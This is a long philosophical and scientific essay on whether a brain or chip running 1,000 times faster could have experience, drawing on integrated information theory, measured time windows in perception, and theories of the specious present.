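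Their model is a row of seven on-off units labelled $a$ to $g$. Each unit connects strongly to the neighbour on one side, weakly to the neighbour on the other side and with medium strength to itself. A second row, outside the conscious system, receives sound from the ear and passes it along from $g$ to $a$, so the latest sound is at $g$ and older sounds are closer to $a$. The first row copies the second row's pattern. If one brief note has just sounded and another sounded 90 milliseconds earlier, units $g$ and $d$ are on and the rest are off.

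Comolatti and colleagues calculated the causal structure of such a row. Of its 127 possible groups of units, 79 have causal power that isn't just the sum of what their parts have. Some of these correspond to what they call moments, which range from an instant to the whole experienced present. Because the connections are lopsided, each moment points in one direction. For example, the group $cdef$ has its cause in units $d$, $e$ and $f$, towards the "now" end, and its effect in $c$, $d$ and $e$, towards the "then" end. Neighbouring moments overlap, every overlap is itself a moment, and two overlapping moments combine into a longer one. Comolatti and colleagues argue that this matches how a melody feels, because each note slips away from now while the notes still form a whole.

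In their example, each unit's state covers about 30 milliseconds of clock time, the assumed grain, so the seven units together hold a trace of about 210 milliseconds. A single 30-millisecond state can therefore support an experience of a much longer period. They predict that a longer row would lengthen the experienced present in proportion to the number of units.

They don't discuss accelerated hardware, but their account has fairly clear implications for it. If a fast chip contained such a row as part of a conscious system, with everything including the noise running 1,000 times faster, the row's grain would be 30 microseconds and it would hold a trace of 210 microseconds. The pattern of units and the table would be the same as in the brain, and so would the structure. By inference, the notes should seem to flow as they do for us, even though the whole present covers less time than one cycle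 of a musical note in the room. Since the theory doesn't derive the feeling of length from clock time, a 210-microsecond present shouldn't feel short.

This holds only if the input also runs 1,000 times faster. Suppose a similar row handles vision, and a lamp in the room flashes twice, for 30 milliseconds each time, with 60 milliseconds of darkness in between. At natural speed, both flashes fit into one present. For the fast chip, the first flash lasts 30 seconds of model time and fills every unit in the row long before it ends. The chip would never experience the two flashes together, although its experience should still flow.

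Comolatti and colleagues say they are explaining why moments seem to slip away, not how fast they seem to go. They suggest that changes in the strength of connections could explain why time seems to slow down or speed up under drugs or strong emotion. On that account, the felt pace changes only if the structure changes, and uniform rescaling wouldn't change the structure. But the account describes one present at a time, so it doesn't settle how much experience a long run contains.

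The proposal is also quite speculative. Nobody knows where in the brain felt time has its basis, and Comolatti and colleagues only conjecture that rows of this kind are found in areas such as the auditory cortex. Their seven-unit example shows that the structure is possible, but not that it is the feeling of time.

### Can $\Phi$ be defined in continuous time?

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that $\Phi$ is not well defined for physical systems in general. The two switches have four possible states and change at definite moments, but the voltages in a neuron or an analog chip vary continuously, so someone has to decide how to divide them into states before making a table.

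One difficulty is choosing what should replace the missing signal when we cut a connection. With the switches, we used a signal that was on half the time, which treats both states equally. It is much less clear how to treat all voltages equally. If we make all voltages between 0 and 1 volt equally likely, there is a 50% chance of a value below half a volt. But the energy in a capacitor is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if we make all energies in the same range equally likely, the chance is only 25%. Neither choice is obviously right, and they can give different values of $\varphi$ for the same chip and might even put its peak at different time steps.

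This is a problem for integrated information theory because $\Phi$ is supposed to be a fact about the system itself. If $\Phi$ depends on how someone chooses to describe the chip, it can't be the amount of experience the chip has.

Proponents could reply that nature is discrete at the smallest scale. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* mentions hypothetical "atomic units" of causal power. If systems had finitely many states and time had a smallest step, every system would have a table, and continuous equations would be approximations, as Ruffini also suspects. This reply is coherent, but it makes the definition of experience depend on an unsettled question in physics.

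It also introduces a time step that doesn't shrink when the chip speeds up. If the smallest time step is the same everywhere, a chip running 1,000 times faster than a brain goes through a thousandth as many of these steps per model second. This wouldn't matter if the peak stayed at the level of whole neuron circuits and their tables matched the brain's. But the chip's electrons and atoms don't speed up with its circuits, so we can't assume the peak would stay at that level.

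Even for discrete systems, what to maximise is disputable. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) lists integrated information as one of several measures that could select a system's grain, and describes the right choice as an open question. The definition of integrated information is also still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* uses a revised version of $\varphi$ that takes more account of how many alternatives a system has, and its example of two AND gates shows that such details can determine which units are selected.

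A different objection, the "unfolding argument", concerns evidence. Tononi and Koch accept that a network without any loops could in principle reproduce a brain's outputs for a limited time while having a $\Phi$ of zero. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that experiments could never confirm the theory's claim about such a network, because experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do. A fast chip and a simulation that gave identical answers would raise the same problem. Defenders reply that behaviour is only a starting point, and that we can use a theory that succeeds with human brains in cases where behaviour misleads. The theory remains contested. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites both a 2025 commentary by its critics, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, and the reply by Tononi and other proponents, *Consciousness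 or pseudo-consciousness?*

### Finding the grain of a real brain

Even if $\Phi$ is well defined, nobody can calculate it for a brain. A system of $n$ on-off units has $2^n$ states, and its table must list every one. The row of seven units has 128 states. The 302 neurons of a roundworm would have about $8 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding the grain would require checking the possible cuts for every candidate set of units at every candidate time step.

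Researchers have tested a related prediction by disturbing the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response. Tononi and Koch report that the response is widespread and varied when people are conscious, but local or uniform in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. These results support a link between consciousness and integration, but they don't identify the time step at which integration is greatest, so they can't show that this time step would shrink in a faster brain.

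The figures for the human grain are therefore estimates. In 2014 Tononi and Koch suggested that the grain might be neurons over about 100 milliseconds. Comolatti and colleagues assume about 30 milliseconds, partly because this fits experiments on the shortest intervals people can perceive. They expect the grain to depend on the time constants of synapses and cells, which is plausible, but they don't derive 30 milliseconds from those constants. Until someone does, the match between this figure and the timing of human perception is weak evidence for the theory, because they chose the figure partly to fit that timing.

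## The time windows measured in human perception

Psychologists have measured many time windows in human perception, including the shortest interval people can perceive. These windows range from a few milliseconds to about three seconds, and their length depends heavily on the task.

### One flash or two

When two brief flashes come close enough together, people see only one. Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, showed volunteers pairs of 40-millisecond flashes separated by 10 to 50 milliseconds. They mixed in single flashes that lasted as long as a pair, so nobody could use the total length as a clue. People began to see two flashes at a gap of roughly 25 to 55 milliseconds, depending on the person.

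Other tasks give different figures. In 1961 Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick found that people need about 20 milliseconds between two events to tell which came first, whether the events are lights, sounds or touches. Yet two clicks only a couple of milliseconds apart can sound different from a single click. A flickering light looks steady to most people at around 60 flashes a second, but Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) found in *The speed of sight* that this limit differed by up to about 30 flashes a second between healthy people.

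Samaha and Postle suspected that the differences between people came from the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head. They recorded it with electrodes on the scalp and analysed data from 20 of their 23 volunteers. People with faster rhythms could detect shorter gaps. The correlation was −0.50 when they measured the rhythm with eyes closed and −0.61 just before the flashes.

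Their explanation is that two flashes tend to merge if they fall within the same cycle. At 9 cycles a second, a cycle lasts about 110 milliseconds, just long enough for two 40-millisecond flashes and a 30-millisecond gap. At 11.5 cycles a second, it lasts about 85 milliseconds, so the second flash runs into the next cycle. But Samaha and Postle point out that the flashes may not merge, and that the second might instead go unseen because it arrives at a bad point in the cycle.

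### Combining sights and sounds

When a single flash comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes. In *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, 22 volunteers watched a single flash while hearing two beeps 36 to 204 milliseconds apart. On average, the illusion was strong up to a gap of about 100 milliseconds, the length of a typical alpha cycle. People with longer alpha cycles had the illusion over longer gaps, with a correlation of 0.70.

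The experimenters then passed a weak alternating current through the scalp, either at the volunteer's own alpha frequency or 2 cycles a second above or below it. The slower current widened the window and the faster one narrowed it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose the frequency.

The brain doesn't always combine features that reach the eye at the same time. In 1997 Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people patterns that kept changing both colour and direction of movement. Viewers matched each colour with the direction from slightly earlier, as if the brain took 70 or 80 milliseconds longer to process motion than colour.

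### Whether the alpha rhythm sets the window

Some later experiments failed to find the link. In *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding within and across the senses*, Buergers and Noppeney (2022) tested two-flash discrimination in three sensory contexts and concluded that their results count against a profound role for alpha. *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution*, a repeat of Samaha and Postle's experiment, reproduced only some of the findings. The link it found may be very small and did not extend to flicker.

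Two reviews disagree about the link between alpha frequency and these windows. Samaha and Romei (2024), in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, combined 27 experiments and defend the link, noting that many of the reported failures still had results in the predicted direction. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024), in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, argue that researchers analyse their data in very different ways and that no one has yet shown that alpha frequency causes the windows. Each review has an author who ran one of the disputed experiments.

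Stimulation experiments haven't settled whether a faster alpha rhythm shortens the window. In *The Effect of Alpha tACS on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, a current of 10 cycles a second made people see two flashes as one more often, but only on one side of their vision. The experiment compared this current with one of 18 cycles a second and with a sham, so it didn't test the effect of changing the alpha rhythm's speed.

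Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, did vary the speed of the alpha rhythm, but they studied judged duration. Their 18 volunteers learned a 600-millisecond duration, then judged whether a grey circle had stayed on screen for the same time. Each did this while receiving electrical stimulation at their own alpha frequency, at 2 cycles a second below it, and at 2 cycles a second above it. Faster stimulation made the circle seem to last longer, as if an internal clock were ticking faster. The fastest and slowest conditions differed reliably, but neither differed reliably from the middle one. The volunteers' precision didn't change.

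If alpha were a clock of this kind, people with naturally fast rhythms might also judge durations as longer. But Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, tested 55 people and linked alpha frequency to how sensitive they were to differences in duration. That is closer to the effect on precision that Mioni and colleagues looked for and didn't find. Mioni's group recorded brain waves only on an earlier day, so they couldn't confirm that the current had changed the rhythm.

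A fast alpha rhythm may also be a sign of a generally efficient visual system. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia on images that were made harder to see by a second image shown afterward. Alpha frequency was related to performance even when the two images were more than one alpha cycle apart, which a simple one-cycle window wouldn't predict. A modest link between alpha speed and fine timing seems likely, at least in some tasks, but the evidence that each cycle is a unit of experience is weak.

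### Line offsets that cancel

The best evidence for a much longer window comes from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed viewers a vertical line for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side. Viewers see two streams of lines spreading from the centre but not the first line, because the later ones mask it.

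If the lower half of the first line is shifted slightly to the right, the whole stream appears shifted to the right, even though the later lines are straight. If a later line is shifted to the left, the two shifts can cancel, and viewers then do no better than chance when asked which way the stream was shifted.

In the first experiment, ten people saw opposite shifts 290, 450 or 570 milliseconds apart. On average, the shifts cancelled at 290 and 450 milliseconds, but at 570 viewers reported the later shift. The experimenters then explained the display and asked people to report only the first shift. Nobody could do this at 290 milliseconds, and about half couldn't at 450. The window therefore lasts between roughly 290 and 450 milliseconds, depending on the person.

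One could explain this with a sliding window that merges any two shifts less than about 400 milliseconds apart. A second experiment tested this with three shifts:

| Time after the first line | Direction of shift |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | one way |
| 330 ms | the opposite way |
| 490 ms | the first way again |

The first two shifts cancelled, and viewers could report the third. A sliding window should have merged the second and third shifts, which were only 160 milliseconds apart. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the first two fell in one window and the third in the next.

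They also removed the first shift and left the other two. Viewers could now report both, although the shifts were still only 160 milliseconds apart. The first window must therefore have started when the first line appeared, not when the first shift did. In a further experiment, three shifts in the second window merged with one another but not with those in the first.

Each of these analyses included only eight to ten people, but the effects were large. When two shifts cancel, viewers might see a straight line, or they might see one shift on some trials and the opposite shift on others. Both would give chance performance, so chance performance doesn't show which they see. Because the window began with the display, it is also unclear when windows would begin in ordinary life, where there is always something to see.

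### From the eye to a report

Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded brain activity from 18 people who watched a shorter version of the display. They trained a computer to tell from the recordings which trials contained a shift. It could do so from about 200 milliseconds after the shift appeared, using activity mostly from the back of the head. The recordings also showed when individual shifts occurred, even though viewers couldn't report those shifts separately.

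A different pattern, further forward on the head, became dominant between about 360 and 570 milliseconds after the display began. Starting at about 460 milliseconds or later, the recordings also showed whether a viewer would report the shift correctly. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci interpret the change in pattern as the move from unconscious processing to a single combined percept.

The timing is similar to the window found in the earlier experiments, but we can't tell from it exactly when the experience occurs. Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge that the later pattern may reflect the decision about which button to press. They also distinguish when the brain represents an event from when the person experiences it.

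Other experiments have found that an event can affect how people perceive a stimulus that disappeared several hundred milliseconds earlier. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues found that a cue given up to 400 milliseconds after a faint image helped people detect the image. The cue may have made people experience an image they would otherwise have missed, or it may have helped them remember one they had already seen.

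### Groups of two or three seconds

The neuroscientist Ernst Pöppel proposed that the brain groups events into units of about three seconds. Part of his evidence was that people can easily tap along with a regular beat as long as the beats are no more than about three seconds apart, and that when people look at a drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways, their view of it tends to switch every few seconds.

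Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), in *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, looked for such a window using film clips. They cut the clips into pieces and rearranged them, so viewers had to put events back together over shorter or longer stretches of time. In two experiments, the clips became abruptly harder to follow when the rearrangement covered two to three seconds.

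In 2017, the psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence for a three-second unit and found that most of it didn't fit. Different tasks gave different durations, and many showed gradual change rather than a limit. Even a clear limit could come from memory, so losing track of a rearranged film doesn't show that each experience lasts three seconds.

Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, are more sympathetic to the longer window. They distinguish brief "functional moments", in which the brain processes events without awareness, from an "experienced moment" that can last a few seconds. A listener hears the opening of "Hey Jude" as two words in order, but also as one phrase. Kent and Wittmann criticize most theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory, for dealing only with the brief moments. The seven-unit row that Comolatti and colleagues later proposed covers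 210 milliseconds, so it would have to be much longer to account for a phrase.

### Snapshots or a stream

Herzog and his colleagues think perception is discrete. On their account, the brain processes events unconsciously and in fine detail, then produces a percept at the end of each window. The percept can include how fast something moved and how long it lasted, so a series of separate percepts could still give an impression of smooth movement. If they are right, Seth's observation that experience seems to flow isn't evidence that it changes continuously.

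A continuous process can also produce time windows. *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* describes a rival "rhythmic" account, in which neurons become more and less responsive over each alpha cycle, so perception is better at some moments than others but never stops. The paper finds that current evidence doesn't clearly favour either account.

White was also sceptical of frames in a 2018 review, partly because the proposed frames have such different lengths. A 100-millisecond alpha cycle can't be the same frame as a 450-millisecond window for line offsets. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* describes four experiments in which flickering patterns interfered with different visual tasks. The most disruptive rate was about 4 flickers a second when hidden images were breaking into awareness, 10 when people searched for a target,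 and 25 when they perceived illusory outlines. These differences suggest that vision has no master clock and involves several processes, each with its own timing.

Like continuity, discreteness doesn't require a particular speed. A brain that produced a percept every 400 milliseconds would produce one every 400 microseconds if every process in it ran 1,000 times faster.

### Why the windows last as long as they do

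Some of the delay arises in the eye, where human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds to begin signalling to the brain, according to Mogensen. Inside the brain, one important source of slowness is the NMDA receptor, a channel at many excitatory synapses. It lets current through for around 100 milliseconds after a signal arrives, compared with a few milliseconds for a fast receptor.

Neurons can keep a signal going for longer still by exciting one another in loops. Suppose a group of neurons has activity $r$ that would fade with a time constant $\tau$, but the group feeds a fraction $w$ of its activity back to itself. With an outside input $I$,

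$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + wr + I$$

The activity then fades with a longer time constant,

$$\tau_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\tau}{1-w}$$

If $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds and $w$ is 0.8, the loop's time constant is 500 milliseconds. With fast receptors and a $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds, $w$ would have to be 0.99 to give the same time constant. That loop would be hard to keep stable, because strengthening it by slightly more than 1% would make the activity grow without limit. Slow receptors therefore make long windows much easier to build.

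Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues used a network of this general kind in a computer model of their experiments. The model stores each shift separately and adds them up at the end of the window, and the network then selects a direction. The model reproduces the results well, but the researchers set the length of the window themselves, at 425 milliseconds for most simulations, so the model doesn't explain why the window lasts that long.

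Different parts of the brain also have different natural timescales. Researchers can measure these by how long a neuron's firing tends to stay elevated after a chance increase. In 2014 John Murray and colleagues measured this in monkeys and found timescales of under 100 milliseconds in some sensory areas and around 300 milliseconds in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues showed in 2015 that a model of the monkey cortex could produce a similar gradient if excitatory connections were stronger in the higher areas.

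Longer timescales appear when people follow a story. In 2008 Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching silent films that had been cut into pieces and shuffled. Early visual areas responded much the same way whatever the order, but some higher areas responded consistently only when the pieces were many seconds long.

### Northoff's temporo-spatial theory

The theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Georg Northoff set out with Zirui Huang in 2017 makes these timescales central. It holds that experience depends on how the brain's spontaneous activity is organised in time and space. Slow waves contain faster ones, and the brain adjusts its rhythms to events in the world. According to Kent and Wittmann, the theory includes fluctuations from one cycle a second down to one every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

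There is some evidence that timescales change when people lose consciousness. In 2021 Federico Zilio, Northoff and colleagues reported unusually long timescales in people under anaesthesia and in patients left unresponsive by brain injuries. But anaesthetics and injuries also change which brain areas communicate and how strongly, so these brains hadn't just slowed down uniformly. We therefore can't tell whether the longer timescales caused the loss of consciousness or only accompanied it.

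The theory may sound like a version of the absolute-rate view, but the relation between slow and fast waves would survive uniform rescaling. Researchers often describe it with a power law. If the power of the waves at frequency $f$ is

$$P(f) = Af^{-\beta}$$

then running everything $s$ times faster gives

$$P_{\text{fast}}(f) = A s^{\beta-1}f^{-\beta}$$

Speeding up the hardware shifts the range of frequencies upwards but doesn't change the exponent $\beta$, which sets the balance between slow and fast waves. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a fluctuation that took 10 seconds takes 10 milliseconds. The brain would still adjust to events in the world, provided that its surroundings sped up with it. Northoff's theory would therefore require a particular speed only if the frequencies themselves were essential to it.

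### What the windows imply about speed

If a chip copied the human visual system exactly but ran 1,000 times faster, and watched a screen sped up by the same factor, two line shifts 330 microseconds apart would cancel, and a third shift at 490 microseconds would remain separate. If the chip watched an ordinary screen instead, the first two shifts would be five and a half minutes apart in model time and wouldn't cancel. The loop equation gives the same result, because speeding up the neurons divides $\tau$ by 1,000 but leaves $w$ unchanged.

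Every human percept we know of takes at least tens of milliseconds to form, but that doesn't show that the chip can't have experience. A measured window of 100 milliseconds is only the time the process takes in human tissue. To rule out experience in a process with the same structure that takes 100 microseconds, we would also have to assume that the length of the process in clock time helps to produce the experience, and isn't just a result of how quickly receptors and loops work.

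Human experiments can't easily supply this premise, because people vary so little. The longest windows for line offsets are only about 1.6 times as long as the shortest, and the fastest alpha rhythms are about 1.6 times as fast as the slowest. People at both ends of these ranges have experience, so experience doesn't require one exact duration, but such a small variation is little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold change.

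There is also some evidence that the length of the window depends on how much work the brain has to do. One follow-up to the line experiments states this as its main finding in its title, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*. If the window ends when the brain has finished its work, a faster brain should reach that point sooner, so the duration looks more like a result of the process than a separate requirement.

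A defender of the absolute-rate view could support the missing premise by identifying something that only a long process can do, but no one has found such a thing for a 100-millisecond window. The defender could instead argue that an experience must last a certain amount of clock time to be an experience of a melody or a movement. Experiments on flashes and line offsets don't test that claim, because they measure which events people can tell apart, not how long the resulting experience lasts.

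## Whether the experienced present has a fixed physical length

Suppose someone whistles three notes, C, D and E, each lasting a third of a second. The C is over before the E begins, yet the listener hears a rising phrase that all seems to be happening now. Strictly, the present is only the boundary between past and future, which is too short to contain even one note. If hearing a phrase requires an experience that lasts as long as the phrase, a brain running 1,000 times faster than normal might be unable to hear it.

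The specious present is the short stretch of time that seems present all at once. The term comes from E. R. Clay, who observed that all the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to be contained in the present. Clay was a pseudonym of Robert Kelly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*. William James made the term famous in 1890. He thought that we perceive time in blocks with a front and a back end, and that we perceive one note as following another only because both belong to the same block. In his view, the block stays still while events stream through it, like a rainbow on a waterfall.

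Estimates of how long the experienced present lasts differ about fortyfold. James put it at around 12 seconds, while the philosopher Galen Strawson suggests 300 milliseconds. Barry Dainton prefers half a second or less, and Michael Lockwood a second or a second and a half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* suggests testing the longer figures by clapping three times, about a second apart, and asking at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. The windows of two or three seconds that psychologists have measured may reflect how the brain groups events rather than how much we experience at once.

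All these estimates are for people whose brains run at biological speed. The same source uses a separate unit for felt duration, the "second*", to distinguish it from clock duration. For us the two usually match, so it rarely matters which one an estimate refers to. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a present of one second* might last a millisecond by the clock.

### Three models of hearing a phrase

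Three experiences in a row don't necessarily make an experience of a phrase. Dainton imagines five people standing in line with their eyes closed, facing a tennis match. Each in turn opens their eyes for a moment. Together they see the ball in five positions, but none of them sees it move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts most explanations of what these people lack into three models.

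On the cinematic model, experience is a series of momentary or very brief states, each as static as a frame of film. Philippe Chuard, who defends this view, accepts that we don't directly perceive change. We only seem to, because the states follow one another closely, we remember the earlier ones, and we can't detect small gaps between them.

The retentional model also uses momentary or very brief states, but each one represents a stretch of time. In Edmund Husserl's version, the state of someone hearing a melody includes an impression of the current note, "retentions" that present the earlier notes as just past, and some expectation of what comes next. More recent versions add that a representation needn't share the properties of what it represents, so a brief state can represent a whole second. Michael Tye suggests that everything a person experiences between waking and falling asleep belongs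 to one experience, which represents the whole period.

In C. D. Broad's theory, each act of awareness is momentary but its contents really extend over time, so a single act can take in both the C and the D. This creates a problem of repetition, because a click during the D would fall under many successive acts, and the listener should therefore hear it many times.

On the extensional model, the experience itself extends over time. Its earlier parts present the C and its later parts present the E. Bertrand Russell explained in 1915 how such experiences could join into a stream without repeating anything. If only two notes fit into one present, C and D form one experience and D and E form another. Hearing the D is part of both experiences, so the listener hears it only once. Dainton and Ian Phillips defend versions of this model.

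In *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, Hoerl finds it surprisingly hard to say exactly what distinguishes the three models. Changing a brain's speed helps tell them apart, because it changes how long each experience lasts but not the order of the underlying states.

### The phrase at 1,000 times the speed

Suppose a brain emulation receives the three notes as recorded input, and both the emulation and the input run at 1,000 times normal speed. The phrase then takes one millisecond. If the specious present is as long as Lockwood thinks, the whole phrase fits into one specious present. On a shorter estimate, the phrase would span several overlapping presents, but the same reasoning would apply.

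The cinematic model can accommodate the fast run. The same static states occur in the same order, and the emulated person remembers the C just as well when the E arrives. If the states are strictly momentary, a millisecond can contain as many as a second, since both contain infinitely many instants. If the states are brief instead, each becomes shorter. Chuard's explanation requires only that the gaps be too small for the listener to detect, and they shrink along with everything else.

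On the retentional model, the state that occurs during the E represents all three notes in order. The fast run contains the same state for a thousandth of the time. The state can still represent a second, because it never had to last as long as the phrase. Tye's version gives an extreme example, in which a waking day of 16 model hours would be one experience that lasts 58 seconds and could still represent 16 hours. Broad's theory doesn't allow this, because it holds that the contents of experience really occupy the time they seem to occupy, and in the fast run they occupy a millisecond.

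The extensional model has a similar difficulty. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends the rule that if an experience seems to present a temporal property, the experience itself has that property. For example, if the E seems to come after the D, then the experience of the E comes after the experience of the D. Illusions are not counterexamples, because the rule matches experience to how events seem.

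Phillips argues that time is a special case because experiences themselves have an order and a duration, whereas they have no colour. It makes no sense to ask which of two experiences was redder, but anyone who sees traffic lights change from amber to red can say which experience came first, and anyone who hears two knocks at the door can say whether hearing the first took longer than hearing the second.

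He accepts the rule's implication that someone who experiences an event as lasting two seconds must have an experience that lasts two seconds. The emulated person's experience of the phrase lasts a millisecond, so under this rule she can't hear the phrase as lasting a second. The same follows at 1/2,400 of biological speed, where hearing the phrase takes 40 minutes.

Even so, the rule allows her to have experiences, such as hearing a phrase that seems to last a millisecond. But she would still call the phrase a second long, and if she sang along, she would time her notes to fit a second of model time. She would be wrong about the length of everything she heard. This is awkward for Phillips, because much of the appeal of his rule is that it doesn't make experience systematically misleading about itself.

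Someone who concludes that she has no experience at all must also assume that no experience can be as short as a millisecond. Estimates of the shortest human experiences range from 25 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the task and the stimulus. These figures, like those for the time windows in perception, come only from brains running at their usual speed.

### Sharing order and proportion but not length

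Phillips can avoid this problem because he doesn't think we experience events as having absolute durations, such as two seconds. He applies the matching rule to succession, order, relative duration and simultaneity. The strict rule would require an experience to take exactly as long as the phrase seems to take, but this weaker rule lets the experience run uniformly faster or slower, as the proportion view does. In the fast run, the three notes still come in order and have equal lengths, so the emulated person's experience can match what she hears.

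Phillips points out that a film, unlike a novel, normally uses its own timing to show the timing of events, at least within a scene. But a slow-motion replay of a hummingbird keeps the order and proportions of the wingbeats while making them longer, and viewers don't conclude that the bird was beating its wings slowly. The comparison with film therefore supports the weaker rule better than the strict one.

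One attraction of the extensional model is its simple explanation of how we experience time: notes seem to follow one another because our experiences of them really do. Under the weaker rule, however, an experience doesn't have to last as long as what it presents, so the model no longer explains our sense of length in this way. Yet a listener who hears a single phrase in a quiet room seems to have some sense of whether it was short or long.

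Phillips could say that the listener compares the phrase with her own thoughts. Mogensen reports that Phillips uses such comparisons to explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies, when people's thoughts speed up. In the fast run, thoughts and notes speed up together, so the comparison gives the usual result. But a retentionalist can give the same explanation, and can also ask why an experience must share the order of events if it needn't share their length. Phillips answers that when we reflect on our own experience, we can't make sense of hearing the C before the D while the experience of the D came first. But we can imagine that hearing a phrase took less clock time than we thought, which gives him a reason to treat order and length differently.

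An extensionalist could instead keep the strict rule but apply it to felt duration. A phrase that seems to last a second would then need an experience with one second of felt duration, which might take only a millisecond by the clock. This requires felt duration to be a real feature of a stretch of experience, with its own scale. Lee (2013) argues in *Subjective Duration* that no such scale exists. One of his arguments uses the "oddball" effect, in which an unusual item in a series of otherwise identical ones seems to last longer than the rest. If the effect stretched a single scale for all experience, an unusual sound should also make a light flickering at the same time appear to flicker more slowly. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman found that it doesn't. This is evidence against a single scale for all experience, though hearing and vision might still have separate scales.

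### Why the units of experience must shrink too

Phillips's reply to another objection shows why defenders of the extensional model should not insist on a fixed clock length. In an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit, an experimenter quickly taps a person's wrist five times, then taps five times 10 centimetres up the arm and five times another 10 centimetres up. People feel the taps hopping up the arm at roughly even intervals. They feel the second tap slightly above the wrist, although the taps that seem to cause this shift haven't happened yet. If only the first five taps occur, people correctly feel all of them at the wrist.

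Dainton explains this by saying that the brain waits before producing an experience. Phillips calculates that it would have to wait at least 240 milliseconds. He prefers the view that the basic units of experience are about half a second long, and that there is no fact about where someone feels the second tap apart from what she feels over the surrounding half-second.

Suppose these units had to last half a second by the clock. In a run at 1,000 times biological speed, one unit would cover more than eight minutes of model time, so where the emulated person felt a tap could depend on what happened several minutes later. At 1/2,400 of biological speed, a unit would cover about a fifth of a millisecond of model time, too short to include two taps. Neither result is plausible, so the units should shrink or stretch with the speed of the brain's activity.

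*Experience and Time* presents the more general objection that basic units extended in time make experience depend on the future in an implausible way. Running the emulation faster neither weakens nor strengthens this objection, because the future events that the emulated person's experience depends on are only half a millisecond ahead by the clock but still half a second ahead in model time.

### Lee's argument from memory traces

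Lee (2014), in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, rejects even the weaker matching rule. He thinks the way brains represent time counts against the idea that an experience mirrors the structure of events.

His main argument starts from the assumption, common in cognitive psychology, that information about a past event can affect what we think or do only if a later brain state still contains it. To recognise the three notes as a rising phrase, the brain has to relate the E to the C. The C has stopped by then, so the brain must have kept a trace of it, and traces of all three notes must exist together. Lee concludes that the experience of the phrase depends on this combined state and not on a series of experiences spread over the second.

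Lee thinks the combined state takes some time, perhaps 30 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), because it is a process in the brain. But those 30 milliseconds don't divide into an experience of the C alone followed by an experience of the D. Lee calls such experiences "atomic" because they have no smaller experiences as parts, even though the underlying process has a beginning and an end. At 1,000 times biological speed, the process would take 30 microseconds, and the experience could have the same content.

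The traces would have to change speed by the same factor as the notes. Suppose each trace fades with a time constant of one second, and the brain judges how long ago a note ended by the strength of its trace. At the end of the phrase, the trace of the C has 51% of its strength left and the trace of the D has 72%. If the notes and the traces all run 1,000 times faster, these figures don't change. If only the notes speed up, both traces keep more than 99.9% of their strength, and the brain can hardly tell which note came first.

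Lee's argument is convincing about recognising or reporting a phrase, but an extensionalist can reply that hearing a phrase is different from using information about it. Carlos Montemayor accepts that the brain keeps traces of the kind retentionalists describe but thinks they operate unconsciously. The brain may also represent time in more than one way. Gerardo Viera compares some of its timing processes to ripples on a lake, whose pattern shows how long ago a pebble fell in. He suggests that these drawn-out processes could produce drawn-out experiences, while other kinds of time perception fit Lee's account.

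This disagreement matters more for the structure of experience than for speed. Ripples that spread 1,000 times faster reach the same pattern in a thousandth of the time, just as the faster traces reach the same strengths. But the same pattern then corresponds to a different amount of clock time, so it is no longer obvious what length of time the pattern represents.

### What makes a represented second a second

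On the retentional model, the fast state can represent a second, but something has to determine that it represents a second and not a millisecond. One possibility is the state's causal connection with events outside the brain. In an ordinary person, phrases lasting about a second regularly produce a certain pattern of traces, so the pattern represents a second. A mark on a thermometer similarly represents the temperature that usually brings the mercury up to it.

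On this account, what a pattern represents in the fast run depends on the emulation's history. If the emulation is a copy of an adult brain, its patterns might keep the meaning they acquired in that person's life. The emulated person would then hear the phrase as a second long and be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the emulation had always run fast, in a simulated world at the same speed, events lasting a millisecond would have produced its patterns. The same pattern could represent a second in one emulation and a millisecond in the other, even if the two were identical inside. This is coherent, but it would be strange if their experiences felt different.

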